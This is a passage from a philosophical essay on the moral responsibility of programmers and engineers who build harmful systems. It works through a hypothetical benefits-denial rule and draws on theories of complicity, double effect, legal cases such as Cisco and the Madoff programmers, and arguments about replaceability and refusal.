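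Blomberg (2024), in *Authority-Based Accountability is Causally Extended Accountability*, illustrates the theory with one of its main examples, in which an Olympic athlete, Contender, hires Goon to injure a rival. Goon's promise gives him what the philosopher Joseph Raz called a protected reason, meaning a reason to do as he promised together with a reason to disregard most of the considerations against it. Contender now does the reasoning behind the action that Goon carries out. Contender wants the injury in order to win, so winning becomes the purpose of Goon's action, even if Goon doesn't know why Contender hired him. Contender is accountable for the action having that purpose, meaning that he is open to resentment and perhaps punishment for it.

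The theory also has consequences for executors, which Bazargan-Forward illustrates with a case he calls "Performance Review". As Bernstein describes it in *Reasons and Luck*, the owner of a firm wants to promote men rather than women. A manager promotes a man named Senior purely because his work is outstanding, and Senior deserves the promotion. Bazargan-Forward holds that the owner's reasons nevertheless give the promotion a sexist purpose. In his words, the deliberator's purpose "can affect the deontic status of what the executor does", that is, whether the act is permissible. On this view, the manager is accountable for a morally bad action despite having only good reasons for it.

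If this is right, the code has the official's purpose even if the programmer has a better one. Suppose the programmer believes that the ten-day rule clears out abandoned claims so that the agency can pay everyone else sooner. The purpose of the programmer's work would still be to deny people money they are owed, because the official supplied the reasons.

Bernstein thinks this condemns people who try to reform an institution from within. In her example, Sangheeta becomes a manager at a firm she knows is sexist, hoping to improve it. The firm wants to promote a few women to avoid looking discriminatory. Sangheeta promotes them because they are well qualified, and the firm's attitudes begin to change. On Bazargan-Forward's theory, her promotions take on the firm's cynical purpose and are therefore wrong. Bernstein adds that the result would be even worse for people who join a terrorist organisation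 to sabotage it.

The saboteurs are the easier case for him. In his book, an executor's action gets its purpose from the deliberator only if the executor acts as they agreed, and someone who wrecks the bombs does the opposite. He could also point out that the deliberator gives a purpose to the action, not to the person, so Sangheeta's own motives remain admirable. But she does exactly what the firm wants, and it is very hard to believe that she does wrong by promoting women who have earned it. Bernstein's objection succeeds at least against the claim that a bad purpose higher up is enough to make such an act impermissible.

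Bernstein also doubts that the theory can say who counts as a deliberator. She imagines a nineteen-year-old who picks up a prejudice from videos that TikTok's algorithm shows her, and suggests that TikTok's programmers supply her reasons through the algorithm. Bazargan-Forward could answer that the teenager never agreed to act for the programmers. But Bernstein's point is a good one inside an agency. If clerks must close any claim that the software flags, and the programmer chose the threshold for flagging, the clerks are carrying out the programmer's reasoning. The programmer can therefore be a deliberator for the clerks while being an executor for the official.

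### Purposes that explain nothing

Bazargan-Forward allows a deliberator's reasons to give an action its purpose even when those reasons did not influence the action. In his case "Double Promise", Mastermind offers an assassin a small fee to kill a politician. The assassin accepts, but has already agreed to do it for someone else at a much higher price, and promptly forgets about Mastermind. Bazargan-Forward holds Mastermind accountable for the murder. Bernstein and Blomberg both object that Mastermind only tried to bring the murder about. He answers in the book that the promise remained in effect and the assassin did what it required. He admits that this treats luck in how things turn out as unimportant, but he thinks the argument should stand because philosophers disagree about whether such luck matters morally.

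Bernstein presses the point with a case in which one mastermind pays Suzy to kill a politician and another pays Billy to kill the same man. Suzy's bullet kills him, and Billy's passes through the space where he stood a moment before. If Mastermind can be accountable without having caused the death, it is hard to see why Billy's employer isn't accountable too. Bazargan-Forward can reply that Billy killed no one, so his employer gave a purpose only to a shot that missed.

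Blomberg's objection is more damaging because it challenges the idea of purpose itself. Suppose Goon injures the rival because she insulted him in the street, without realising that she is the person Contender paid him to injure. Contender's wish to win doesn't help explain why Goon injured her, so helping Contender win can't have been the purpose of the injury. Blomberg compares Goon to someone who decides to go to the gym to sleep better, forgets his decision, and goes a week later because a poster has made him want a six-pack. He is doing what he had decided to do, but he isn't doing it to sleep better.

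Blomberg concludes that a deliberator's reasons give an action its purpose only if they help to cause it in the right way. He also rejects Bazargan-Forward's claim that deliberators can change the purpose "on the fly". If Contender learned that someone planned to kill the rival at the competition, and now wanted her injured to keep her away from it, Bazargan-Forward would say that Goon's purpose changed at that moment, even if Contender could no longer reach Goon. Blomberg replies that a man who throws a stone at a neighbour's window out of spite can't turn the throw into a warning if he sees a fire in the kitchen while the stone is in the air. For the same reason, the official could not change a programmer's work from decent to shameful, or back, just by having second thoughts about the rule in another building.

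Blomberg's condition would also change the verdict on "Performance Review". If the manager promoted Senior for his work alone, and the owner's preference had no influence on the choice, the promotion did not have a sexist purpose. The condition helps the benefits programmer less, because the official who told the programmer to write the ten-day rule did so in order to deny claims. The official's reason helps explain why the code exists, whatever the programmer believed.

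Payton's *Divided agency, manipulation, and regret* (2024) questions whether a purpose acquired in this way counts against the executor. The natural reading of the theory is that executors literally act on the deliberator's reasons, but Payton finds that problematic and doubts that Bazargan-Forward means it. The manager, for instance, acts on Senior's record. Payton argues that the view Bazargan-Forward does seem to hold doesn't support his judgments about whether the executor acts permissibly or what the act reveals about their character. Blomberg's own comparison illustrates this worry. A person who rings a friend at half past five to wake them gives the phone's buzzing a purpose, but no one would praise or blame the phone. A programmer, unlike a phone, can be blamed, but only because of something the programmer did, knew or decided.

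The ten-day rule would wrong claimants even if the official had meant well. If the official sincerely thought ten days was plenty, people whose forms took twelve days would still lose the same rent money, and a programmer who knew about the delay would have the same reason to object. The official's motive matters more when the code otherwise looks harmless, because the motive may then be the only sign that anything is wrong.

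## What the engineer knows and intends

Two programmers might write the same code for the ten-day rule, one hoping that claims will fail and the other with no idea that any will. Claimants lose the same money either way, but few people would blame the programmers equally. The difference also matters for premise 1 of the implementer's defence, because a person can adopt an end that somebody else chose first.

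### From sharing the end to not knowing about it

Suppose the programmer shares the official's end. They think benefits are too generous and want late claims to fail. If a fault leaves 400 late claims open over a weekend, they come in on Sunday to close them. If claimants start returning their forms sooner, they suggest a shorter deadline. The official may have had the idea first, but the end is now the programmer's too, and the programmer is to blame for wanting the harm as well as for helping to cause it.

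A second programmer only foresees the harm. A clerk in the post room has shown them that forms take twelve days to come back, so they know the rule will stop payments that are legally due. They dislike the rule, code it anyway, and would be relieved if the official dropped it. They may not know why the official wants it, but knowing what it will do is enough to make them blameworthy. They are less to blame than the first programmer, though probably not by much. A claimant can complain that someone knowingly helped to withhold the rent money, and the programmer's feeling bad about it hardly answers that complaint.

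Suspicion is harder to judge because it comes in degrees. Suppose the programmer has noticed that the agency uses the cheapest post, and thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the rule will cost 3,000 people a month's rent each. The expected loss is 300 months' rent, and emailing the post room to ask about delivery times takes two minutes. If the programmer doesn't ask, that is the main thing they are to blame for. If they ask and get a believable answer that the forms arrive in time, they have done most of what anyone could expect.

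Some people suspect the truth and take care not to confirm it, as when the clerk offers the figures and the programmer asks not to see them. Lawyers call this wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court defined it as believing that a fact is very probably true and taking deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A Hong Kong manufacturer had copied a rival's deep fryer, using one bought in Hong Kong that had no American patent markings. It then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Court treated the manufacturer as knowing about the patent.

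Morally, too, the wilfully ignorant programmer is nearly as bad as the one who foresees the harm. They refused to see the figures because they didn't want to have to stop, so they have decided to write the rule whatever it does. The main point in their favour is that the rule might have turned out to be harmless.

Innocent ignorance does excuse an engineer. If the official shows the programmer a convincing but false report that nearly all forms come back within four days, the programmer is not to blame for coding the rule. A programmer who never thinks about the post is also honestly ignorant, but is to blame for carelessness if a careful person would have thought of it. Lepora and Goodin's formula for blame reflects these differences by making responsibility depend on what the contributor knew.

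### Whether "I intended only working code" is a defence

Many people think it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm on purpose. Philosophers call this the doctrine of double effect and trace it to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. The usual example compares two pilots. One bombs a munitions factory, knowing some people who live nearby will die, and the other bombs the same people to terrify the rest into surrender. Under the doctrine, the first raid may be permissible but the second is not.

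The traditional version has four conditions:

1. The act is not wrong in itself.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the harm.
3. The harm is not the means to the good effect.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify the harm.

A programmer who says "I intended only working code" is claiming to meet the second condition. But this code works only if it closes claims after ten days, so the programmer seems to intend the closures too. The philosopher Philippa Foot raised this sort of problem in 1967 with a story about cavers. A fat man is stuck in the mouth of the cave, and the people trapped behind him have a stick of dynamite. They can't sensibly say they intend only to blow him to pieces and merely foresee his death. Closing a valid claim likewise seems too close to denying the claimant money for anyone to intend one without the other.

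The programmer has a better reply than the cavers. If every claimant returned the form on the ninth day, the software would close no claims and would still pass all its tests. The programmer would be satisfied, but the official's plan would have failed. So the programmer intends the software to close any claim that is late, but doesn't need any claim to be late. Perhaps the programmer meets the second condition, and may meet the third for the same reason, since they get paid whether or not anybody loses money.

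They still fail the fourth condition, because the good effects, a salary and software that runs as specified, don't justify taking a month's rent from 3,000 people. The programmer might add that the new system will pay everyone else three weeks sooner. That would be a real benefit, but the software could provide it without the ten-day rule. The first condition is doubtful too, if knowingly building a system for withholding people's money is already wrong, as making a false passport is.

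Catholic moralists, who developed the doctrine, applied similar reasoning to helpers. They distinguish formal cooperation, in which the helper shares the wrongdoer's intention, from material cooperation, in which the helper does not. Material cooperation can be permissible if the reason is serious enough. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned the view that a servant commits no mortal sin by knowingly carrying the ladder for a master climbing through a window to rape a woman, if he helps for fear of, for instance, being thrown out of the house. The servant could have said that he intended only to carry a ladder, but the Pope evidently did not think that this, together with the fear of losing his place, was enough to clear him of mortal sin.

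Some philosophers, including Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon, doubt that intentions affect whether an act is permissible in the way the doctrine requires. To decide whether to bomb the factory, they would consider what the bombs will do and the reasons for dropping them, not the pilot's state of mind. If they are right, a programmer who says "I intended only working code" tells the claimant something about the programmer's character but doesn't settle whether the programmer should have written the rule.

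### Work that keeps engineers in the dark

A commissioner can arrange a project so that the people working on it don't know what it is for. During the Second World War, young women at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, watched dials and turned knobs on machines that separated uranium for the atomic bomb, and most had no idea what the machines did. The benefits official could divide the programming of the ten-day rule in the same way. One programmer would write a function that counts the days between two dates, another the code that reads scanned forms, and a third the code that changes a claim from open to closed, and a fourth would join the pieces.

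The programmer who wrote the date function is completely excused, because all kinds of software need to count days. The programmer who joined the pieces has seen the whole rule and can claim ignorance only about the post.

Davis calls the general form of this excuse the argument from individual ignorance. According to this argument, most engineers on a large project can't know the whole, so they can't be responsible for what happens. Davis replies that good engineers try to understand how their work fits into the world, so an engineer who literally doesn't know what they are doing "has a lot to account for". He accepts that some military projects reportedly keep most participants ignorant of the purpose, and that some software behaves in ways nobody could have foreseen. Even then, he argues, engineers should try to find out what they need to know to do a good job. His other reply is that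 ignorance removes only blame. If something went wrong, he adds, the engineers must also work out how to prevent it next time.

The physicist Richard Feynman's story about Los Alamos, where scientists designed the atomic bomb, supports the first reply. The army had young technicians doing calculations without telling them what the numbers meant, and they finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to explain the project to them, they invented better methods, worked nights, and finished nine problems in three months. Keeping them ignorant had made them worse at their jobs. But they also worked harder once they knew they were building a bomb, so telling engineers a system's purpose doesn't guarantee that they will question it.

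But Davis's duty to find out covers only what engineers need to know to do a good job, and sometimes that is very little. Someone can write a correct date function without having heard of unemployment benefits. The duty to ask therefore needs another basis, and likely harm provides one. The more damage a system could do, and the more signs there are that it will, the more effort its builders should make to find out.

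Secrecy alone is weak evidence of a bad purpose. A bank has good reason not to tell every programmer how it detects fraud. But a benefits agency applies public law, so it has little honest reason to hide from its own programmer why a deadline is ten days. If the programmer asks and an official says, "You don't need to know that," the programmer has grounds for suspicion and is no longer innocently ignorant.

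The programmer can't investigate everything, and nobody should expect them to audit the agency. But they can first ask the questions that take little effort to ask, and put at least one of them to someone other than the official, who has a reason to lie. The post room clerks have no stake in the deadline. If they give an answer that seems honest but turns out to be wrong, the programmer has an excuse again.

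### Purpose and knowledge in the law

Courts have long disagreed about whether an accomplice must want the crime to succeed or need only know about it. Bazargan-Forward finds no consensus among lawyers. Some require purpose, some think knowledge is enough, and others let the requirement vary with the crime. The disagreement is useful here because the judges had to give reasons, but they were deciding whom to punish or make pay damages, which is a different question from who deserves moral criticism.

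The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known statement of the purpose test in *United States v. Peoni* (1938). Peoni sold counterfeit banknotes to a man named Regno, who sold them to a man named Dorsey. Prosecutors charged Peoni as an accomplice to Dorsey's possession of the notes. Peoni must have known that Regno might resell them, but Hand overturned the conviction. He wrote that an accomplice has to take part in the crime as something he wishes to bring about, and Peoni did not care whether Regno spent the notes or sold them to someone else.

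Another appeals court disagreed two years later in *Backun v. United States*, a case about a man who sold stolen silverware. Judge John Parker thought that someone who sells a gun knowing the buyer plans a murder could hardly escape conviction by showing that he charged full price. An engineer on an ordinary salary, with no stake in what the commissioner does, is in much the same position as Parker's gun seller.

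#### The Zyklon B trial

In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from a firm that had supplied concentration camps with Zyklon B, a poison gas sold for killing lice. They were the owner, Bruno Tesch, his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, and a technician, Joachim Drosihn. The prosecution had to prove that they knew the SS was using the gas to kill people, but not that they wanted it to. The court convicted Tesch and Weinbacher, and the British executed them.

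The court acquitted Drosihn. The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, said that no knowledge of how the camps used the gas could make Drosihn guilty unless he had been in a position to influence the supply or prevent it. This rule is generous to junior staff, and it seems fair to someone who merely works in the same building. It protects the benefits programmer less, because the programmer supplies the code and can at least withhold their own work.

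What the defendants knew also decided an American case about the same gas, the trial of Carl Krauch and other directors of the chemical company IG Farben. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc* (2023), the judges acquitted the defendants of the charge involving the gas because the evidence did not show that they knew what the SS was doing with it.

#### Surveillance technology for China

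The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, was deciding whether members of Falun Gong, a religious movement whose organisations China outlawed in 1999, could sue the American technology company Cisco. The plaintiffs say that Cisco helped design and build the Golden Shield, a surveillance system that Chinese security forces used to find, detain and torture believers. According to their complaint, engineers in San Jose supplied and kept updating a library of "signatures", patterns of online activity that identified individual Falun Gong users. Sherman (2026), in *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco’s technology helped China persecute Falun Gong*, reports that Cisco said in a 2008 presentation that its products could identify over 90 percent of Falun Gong material on the web. No court has tested these allegations at trial.

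The Ninth Circuit held that knowing assistance was enough. It relied on the tribunals that tried war crimes after 1945 and on more recent ones for Yugoslavia and Sierra Leone. Two other federal appeals courts had required purpose, partly because the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, covers people who help "for the purpose of facilitating" a crime. The Ninth Circuit answered that the treaty was never meant to set out the general law.

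The courts even disagreed about why an American tribunal acquitted the banker Karl Rasche after the war. One of the courts that required purpose took the acquittal to mean that Rasche's knowledge was not enough. The Ninth Circuit thought he was acquitted because his actions had not helped enough, and pointed out that the same tribunal convicted another banker, Emil Puhl, for knowingly handling property stolen from camp prisoners.

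Cisco also argued that its tools had lawful uses. The Ninth Circuit replied that Zyklon B did too, and that assistance should be judged by its actual effect. This seems right morally as well, at least for people who know about the effect. But a company and its engineers can know very different things. An engineer who wrote a signature for Falun Gong images knew whom it would find, while one who designed a chip in the same system may not have known that it was going to China.

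#### Knowing who is among the users

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook, which had known that the group used their services. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It required that a helper "consciously and culpably" take part in a wrong so as to help "make it succeed", as Justice Sonia Sotomayor quotes the test in her dissent in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026). The phrase "make it succeed" comes from Hand's opinion in *Peoni*. The companies had given Islamic State the same service they gave everyone and had done little more for it.

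The ruling suggests a position between the two tests, where knowledge counts for more when the help is closely tailored to the wrong. The ten-day rule is tailored about as closely as possible. Builders of general-purpose models may know only that some fraction of users will do harm, and their case is much harder to judge.

#### Where the Cisco case stands

In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe I* (2026), Cisco asked the U.S. Supreme Court to decide whether "mere knowledge rather than purpose" is enough for aiding and abetting liability. The Court declined, and its order of January 9, 2026, limited the case to Cisco's other two questions, on whether two American statutes allow anyone to sue over aiding and abetting at all.

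On June 23, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court answered no to both. The first statute, the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, lets federal courts hear foreigners' claims about violations of international law. The justices held, six to three, that courts may not create new kinds of claim under it, because that is Congress's job and such suits interfere with foreign policy. The second statute allows suits against anyone who "subjects" a person to torture. The Court read that word as excluding people who only help, and two of the three dissenters agreed with that reading.

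In *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe I, et al* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the Ninth Circuit's decision and sent the case back to that court. The remaining dispute is whether the plaintiffs can still bring state-law claims for assault, battery and false imprisonment. Both sides filed briefs on this on September 2, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part II*, whose author joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs.

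Cisco therefore won without the court ruling on what the company knew or whether it had helped. The majority's reasons concern the powers of courts and Congress, so they don't show that the engineers did nothing wrong.

Even the purpose test has a justification that doesn't apply to morality. Prison is a severe punishment, and shopkeepers who feared it whenever they learned something bad about a customer might refuse to serve many people. Moral criticism can be mild or severe, so there is no need to choose between the tests. Knowingly helping makes the programmer blameworthy unless they have a justification or an excuse, and sharing the official's purpose makes them more blameworthy.

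### Madoff's programmers

Jerome O'Hara and George Perez worked as programmers for Bernard Madoff, a New York investment manager, from the early 1990s. Madoff told his clients that he was buying and selling shares for them, but he made no such trades and paid withdrawals with other clients' deposits. O'Hara and Perez maintained the software behind this business on a computer known in the firm as House 17.

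The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment firms, sued both men in November 2009. It alleged that they had written programs to produce thousands of pages of false trading records for regulators and auditors. Some of the programs used random numbers to vary details such as the times of trades. The benefits programmer can't learn from the specification how slow the post is, but somebody who writes code to invent the time of a trade knows that the record is false. If they didn't know that there were no trades at all, they would be fully to blame for deceiving the auditors but less to blame for the clients' losses.

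According to the SEC, the two men tried in 2006 to delete nearly all of these special programs, though copies survived on backup tapes. They withdrew hundreds of thousands of dollars from their own accounts with Madoff, then told him they would produce no more false records. O'Hara's handwritten notes record a decision to stop lying. Madoff told his deputy, Frank DiPascali, to pay them whatever it took to keep them quiet. They accepted more money and changed the software so that DiPascali and others could produce the records themselves, and the fraud went on for two more years.

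At their trial, the programmers' lawyers argued that Madoff and DiPascali had deceived them. In March 2014 a federal jury in Manhattan convicted both men, along with three other former employees, on charges that included conspiracy, securities fraud and falsifying records. In December the judge sentenced each programmer to two and a half years in prison.

If the SEC's account is right, the confrontation in 2006 and what they did next made their position worse. Until then they could have claimed to be confused about what the records were for, but after refusing to produce any more lies they could not plausibly say that they had not noticed any. Their refusal achieved very little, since they handed the same work to DiPascali in a form he could run without them. Deleting the programs destroyed evidence that might have exposed the fraud, and the money they withdrew came out of a pool that Madoff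 owed to other clients as well. They could have taken the programs to the SEC instead. Even resigning without the extra pay would have ended their own part in the fraud, although it would not have alerted Madoff's clients.

Most programmers who discover what their software is for will be doing routine maintenance at the time, and maintenance also contributes to that purpose. Suppose the benefits programmer wrote the ten-day rule in January, trusting the official's false report, and saw the post room's figures in March. In April an update breaks the rule, and the official asks for a fix. The programmer was not to blame for the claims the software closed in January, but if they make the fix, they will be to blame for those it closes in April.

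## Replacement and refusal: "someone else would build it"

The benefits programmer may know exactly what the ten-day rule will do and still see no point in refusing to write it, since the official would just hire somebody else. Davis calls this the argument from replaceability and sets it out in five premises:

1. Something is the cause of an event, or a chief cause, only if it was necessary for the event.
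2. If the programmer does not bring the event about, someone else will.
3. If the event will happen whether or not the programmer brings it about, the programmer is not necessary for it.
4. Anyone who is not necessary for an event is neither its cause nor a chief cause.
5. Nobody is responsible for what they did not cause.

So the programmer is not responsible for the denied claims, even after writing the code that denied them.

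Premise 4 is premise 1 in reverse, which leaves four claims to test. Premise 1 has trouble with events that have more causes than they need, like the killing funded by more donors than necessary. In Davis's example, two hunters shoot the same bystander at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed him, but it would be odd to excuse both hunters.

Premise 2 is a prediction. Davis thinks engineers have made it false in most cases by adopting shared standards, which let an engineer tell an employer that only an unethical engineer would do the job and ask whether the employer really wants one. This is too optimistic about software, because most programmers have made no professional promise and the official could probably find a willing one within weeks. But that is still weaker than premise 2, which says that someone else *will* do it.

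Premise 3 changes the subject from what this programmer did to what somebody would have done. The claims may close no matter who writes the code, but if this programmer writes it, they close because of this programmer's work, and the candidate who was not hired had no part in it. Davis objects that the argument works only if it leaves out the person's own act as a cause, when the question was whether to perform that act. He also rejects premise 5, because engineers take responsibility for problems they did not cause.

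Davis explains the argument's appeal with the philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea that what people call "the cause" depends on why they are asking. Someone who wants to stop the wrongful denials should take replaceability seriously. If fifty programmers would write the rule, removing one won't stop the denials, and it makes more sense to focus on the official. But someone who wants to know whom to blame is asking about the person who actually wrote the rule.

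The argument would also excuse far too many people. If fifty programmers are willing to build the system, each of them can use it as an excuse, and so can the official if an equally ruthless deputy is ready to take over.

### Glover on making no difference

Even if "someone else would build it" is a bad excuse for writing the code, it could still be a good reason to think that refusing is useless. The philosopher Jonathan Glover (2003) judges actions by their consequences, and he finds the argument hard for anyone who does so to answer. He discusses it in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of a paper he published in English in 1975. His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if nobody did this research, but says, truthfully, that someone else will take the job. Glover points out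 that there will always be somebody willing to work as a hired killer or a torturer too, and that few people would accept the excuse from them.

Glover first separates actions that make no difference from those that only seem to make none because the difference is small. In his example, a hundred armed bandits enter a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's meal. The next week they have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every plate instead. Each plate holds a hundred beans, and nobody can notice the loss of one, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm to each villager. If sixty programmers each add a five-second screen to the online claim form, every claimant loses five minutes, and each programmer is responsible for a sixtieth of that.

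The scientist's case is different, because a replacement would do all of the same work. Glover doesn't think it helps to ask what would happen if every scientist took such jobs. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argues that a fair version of the question has to include all the relevant facts, so it becomes "What if every scientist took such a job when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it?" The answer is then the same as it is for one scientist.

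Glover gives more weight to the side effects of taking or refusing the job. A scientist who turns it down can look for useful work, which the other applicants might not have done. If colleagues respect the scientist, accepting makes weapons research more respectable, and refusing on principle makes it slightly less so. Applicants who failed to get the job would have had no such effect, because they would only have complained about the shortage of jobs. Someone who has refused can also campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite.

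Some side effects build on themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. When a currency starts to fall, people lose confidence and sell it, which makes it fall further. Refusals may spiral too, since turning down a project is easier for the third programmer than for the first. Nobody can predict how many refusals it takes to start a spiral, or whether one will start.

Glover admits that side effects won't always be enough to make taking the job wrong. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other offer may influence nobody, so on Glover's view it could be right for them to take the job. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), lecture notes on the paper, describes the worry that people would use such a principle to rationalise all sorts of terrible behaviour. Glover replies partly that a few correct moral conclusions might be better kept quiet. This reply is awkward for engineering,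 where such conclusions would have to be kept from the people asking for advice.

### George and the weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism for and against*, describes a harder version of the scientist's choice. George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, is in poor health and can't find work, and the strain of his wife's job is damaging their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. If he refuses, the post will go to a man with no such scruples, who will probably push the research along faster. The older chemist wants George to have the job partly because the other man's enthusiasm alarms him.

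In this case, refusing makes things worse for George's family and perhaps for the people the weapons might kill. Williams says a utilitarian, who aims to produce the most happiness overall, will think George should obviously accept. Williams thinks this is wrong.

Williams's objection starts from what he calls negative responsibility. If only outcomes matter, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, so George is responsible for the rival's research as well as his own. Williams thinks this leaves out the idea that each person is specially responsible for their own actions. It also lets other people's plans dictate anyone's decisions. George has built part of his life around opposing these weapons, yet he would have to help make them because another man is keen to. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity in the most literal sense, because it separates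 him from the convictions his actions come from.

Williams thinks the objection can't rest on how terrible George would feel in the laboratory, because a consistent utilitarian would call guilt about the best available action irrational and give it little or no weight. Nor does he think that integrity always takes priority. In his other example, a soldier is about to shoot twenty captives, and a visitor named Jim can save nineteen by shooting one himself. Williams supposes that the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot, though not for the utilitarian's reasons.

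The objection has been very influential. Venkatesh's thesis *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons*, which defends utilitarianism, takes it from Williams as the first of three objections to answer.

A consequentialist can reply that George keeps his hands clean while other people suffer for it. Glover compares Williams's view to Solzhenitsyn's line that the lie may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through me. He answers with a story from *The Brothers Karamazov*. A wicked old woman once gave an onion to a beggar, so an angel uses an onion to pull her out of a lake of fire. When other sinners grab hold of her to be saved too, she kicks them away, shouting that it is her onion, and it breaks.

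Glover adds that people confuse admiring someone with agreeing with them. If Jim said he simply couldn't pull the trigger, he would be showing a fine quality that influenced him too strongly. If he said he had read an interesting article and meant to preserve his integrity even though nineteen more people would die, he would be like the woman with the onion.

That reply is good in Jim's case but weaker in George's, because the captives are standing in front of Jim, while the rival's extra effort may never hurt anyone. The benefits programmer's case falls in between, since the claimants are real but far away. Integrity also protects whatever people happen to be committed to, so it gives a programmer who will write anything for money no reason to refuse, and an official devoted to cutting benefits could appeal to it too.

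Williams's principle counts against the programmer, although it sounds much like the implementer's defence. As Gardner's account of complicity implies, writing the rule was the programmer's own act, even though someone else was willing to write it.

### An 80 percent chance of replacement

How much a refusal achieves can be estimated roughly. Suppose the software would wrongly deny 500 people a month. If the programmer refuses, there is an 80 percent chance that the agency replaces them immediately and a 20 percent chance that finding someone takes three months. The expected number of wrongful denials that refusing prevents is:

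0.2 × 3 × 500 = 300

In four cases out of five, the programmer gives up the job and prevents nothing. In the fifth, 1,500 people keep their money for the time being, so refusing averts an average of 300 denials, at least temporarily. If refusing costs the programmer two months' pay and each denial costs someone a month's rent, that benefit is large compared with the programmer's loss. Even with a 99 percent chance of immediate replacement, the average would be 15 denials. Refusing makes no difference only if the programmer is certain to be replaced at once.

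This assumes that the replacement would write the same software. Suppose they would carelessly start the ten days too early, so that 750 people a month lose out. Over the first year, the software wrongly denies 6,000 people if the original programmer stays. If they refuse, the average is 8,550:

0.8 × 12 × 750 + 0.2 × 9 × 750 = 8,550

Refusing would then do more harm than good. But if the replacement writes the same rule and needs an extra month to do it, refusing prevents 500 more denials, 800 in all. Skill can therefore count for or against taking the job, since a skilled programmer might make a cruel system slightly less cruel or get it running sooner.

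The first calculation also leaves out how other people would react. If the next candidate hears why the job is vacant and hesitates, the chance of a three-month delay might rise to 40 percent, which doubles the benefit to 600. If an AI system can write the code, the chance of a delay might fall to almost zero. A delay would also hold up any good the software does, such as paying other claimants sooner.

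By staying, the programmer might get the rule removed. A 10 percent chance of persuading the agency's lawyers to strike it out at the start would prevent 600 denials in the first year on average (0.1 × 12 × 500), twice as many as refusing. But the programmer can usually try to persuade the lawyers first and refuse if that fails, so staying to write the rule is better only if the programmer's influence depends on writing it.

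The person estimating all these percentages would like to keep their job, which could bias the estimates. A programmer who estimates a 10 percent chance of changing the agency's mind should ask why the figure is 10 and not 1, particularly if they have been estimating 10 percent for two years. The arithmetic also doesn't settle whether they are complicit, since complicity on Kutz's account doesn't depend on making a difference.

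### Staying to limit the harm

David Luban's *Complicity and Lesser Evils* examines two lawyers in Nazi Germany who stayed in their posts and could both claim to have made things less bad. Bernhard Lösener was the Interior Ministry's legal specialist on Jewish matters and a Nazi by conviction. In 1935 he flew to Nuremberg to help draft the laws that took away Jews' citizenship and forbade them to marry other Germans. He later presented himself as a secret resister who had fought to keep people of partly Jewish descent outside the legal definition of a Jew. Helmuth James von Moltke, who opposed the Nazis, worked as a lawyer in military intelligence, where he argued for treating prisoners and civilians according to international law. The regime hanged him in January 1945.

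Luban holds that both men saved lives. He tests their careers against Arendt's view that people in such posts should leave, because obedience is support and those who choose a lesser evil soon forget that it is evil. He accepts that officials who stay may get used to what happens around them, and that colleagues who see them at their desks every morning may conclude that nothing is very wrong. But he finds Arendt's position too stark and simple.

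He seems right, since a rule requiring everyone to leave would have required Moltke to leave. But Lösener got his exemptions by drafting the definitions that officials needed to carry out the persecution, while Moltke's legal arguments hindered the regime. A programmer who stays to give the ten-day rule a fair starting date is doing what Lösener did, on an incomparably smaller scale, because he softens the rule by building a working version of it. One who stays on the payments side, refuses to touch the rule and keeps sending the post room's figures to the lawyers is closer to Moltke.

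That doesn't make the first programmer's choice wrong. If a fair starting date saves 250 people a month and nobody else would have thought of it, those people have reason to be glad. But almost anyone in a bad organisation can say "it would be worse without me", so the programmer should be able to name what they have prevented, and should decide in advance what would make them leave.

Glover describes another way of staying, in which the weapons scientist takes the job and works as slowly as possible without getting fired. He is wary of it because it requires constant lying, and people who lie all day at work may find it hard to stop elsewhere. A programmer could similarly drag out work on the ten-day rule for months. This might help more claimants than an open refusal, but neither colleagues nor the lawyers would learn anything from it.

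### Objecting, refusing, resigning and disclosing

A programmer who decides against the rule has several options, which differ in what the programmer would have to give up and in how they affect work already finished.

| Step | Likely cost to the programmer | What it changes | Responsibility already incurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objecting | A worse relationship with the official | Nothing, unless someone listens | Remains, and the objection shows that the programmer knew |
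| Refusing the task | Discipline or dismissal | Ends the programmer's own contribution | Remains, since finished code keeps running |
| Resigning | Income, and perhaps insurance or a visa | Ends the contribution and any influence inside | Remains, and the programmer still owes an explanation |
| Disclosing | Dismissal, lawsuits, difficulty finding work | May stop the rule altogether | Remains, but the programmer may help to undo the harm |

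Objecting is so easy that engineers rarely have an excuse for not doing it. But it is a poor defence for a programmer who then writes the code anyway, because an email in January saying that the forms take twelve days proves that the programmer knew this in February.

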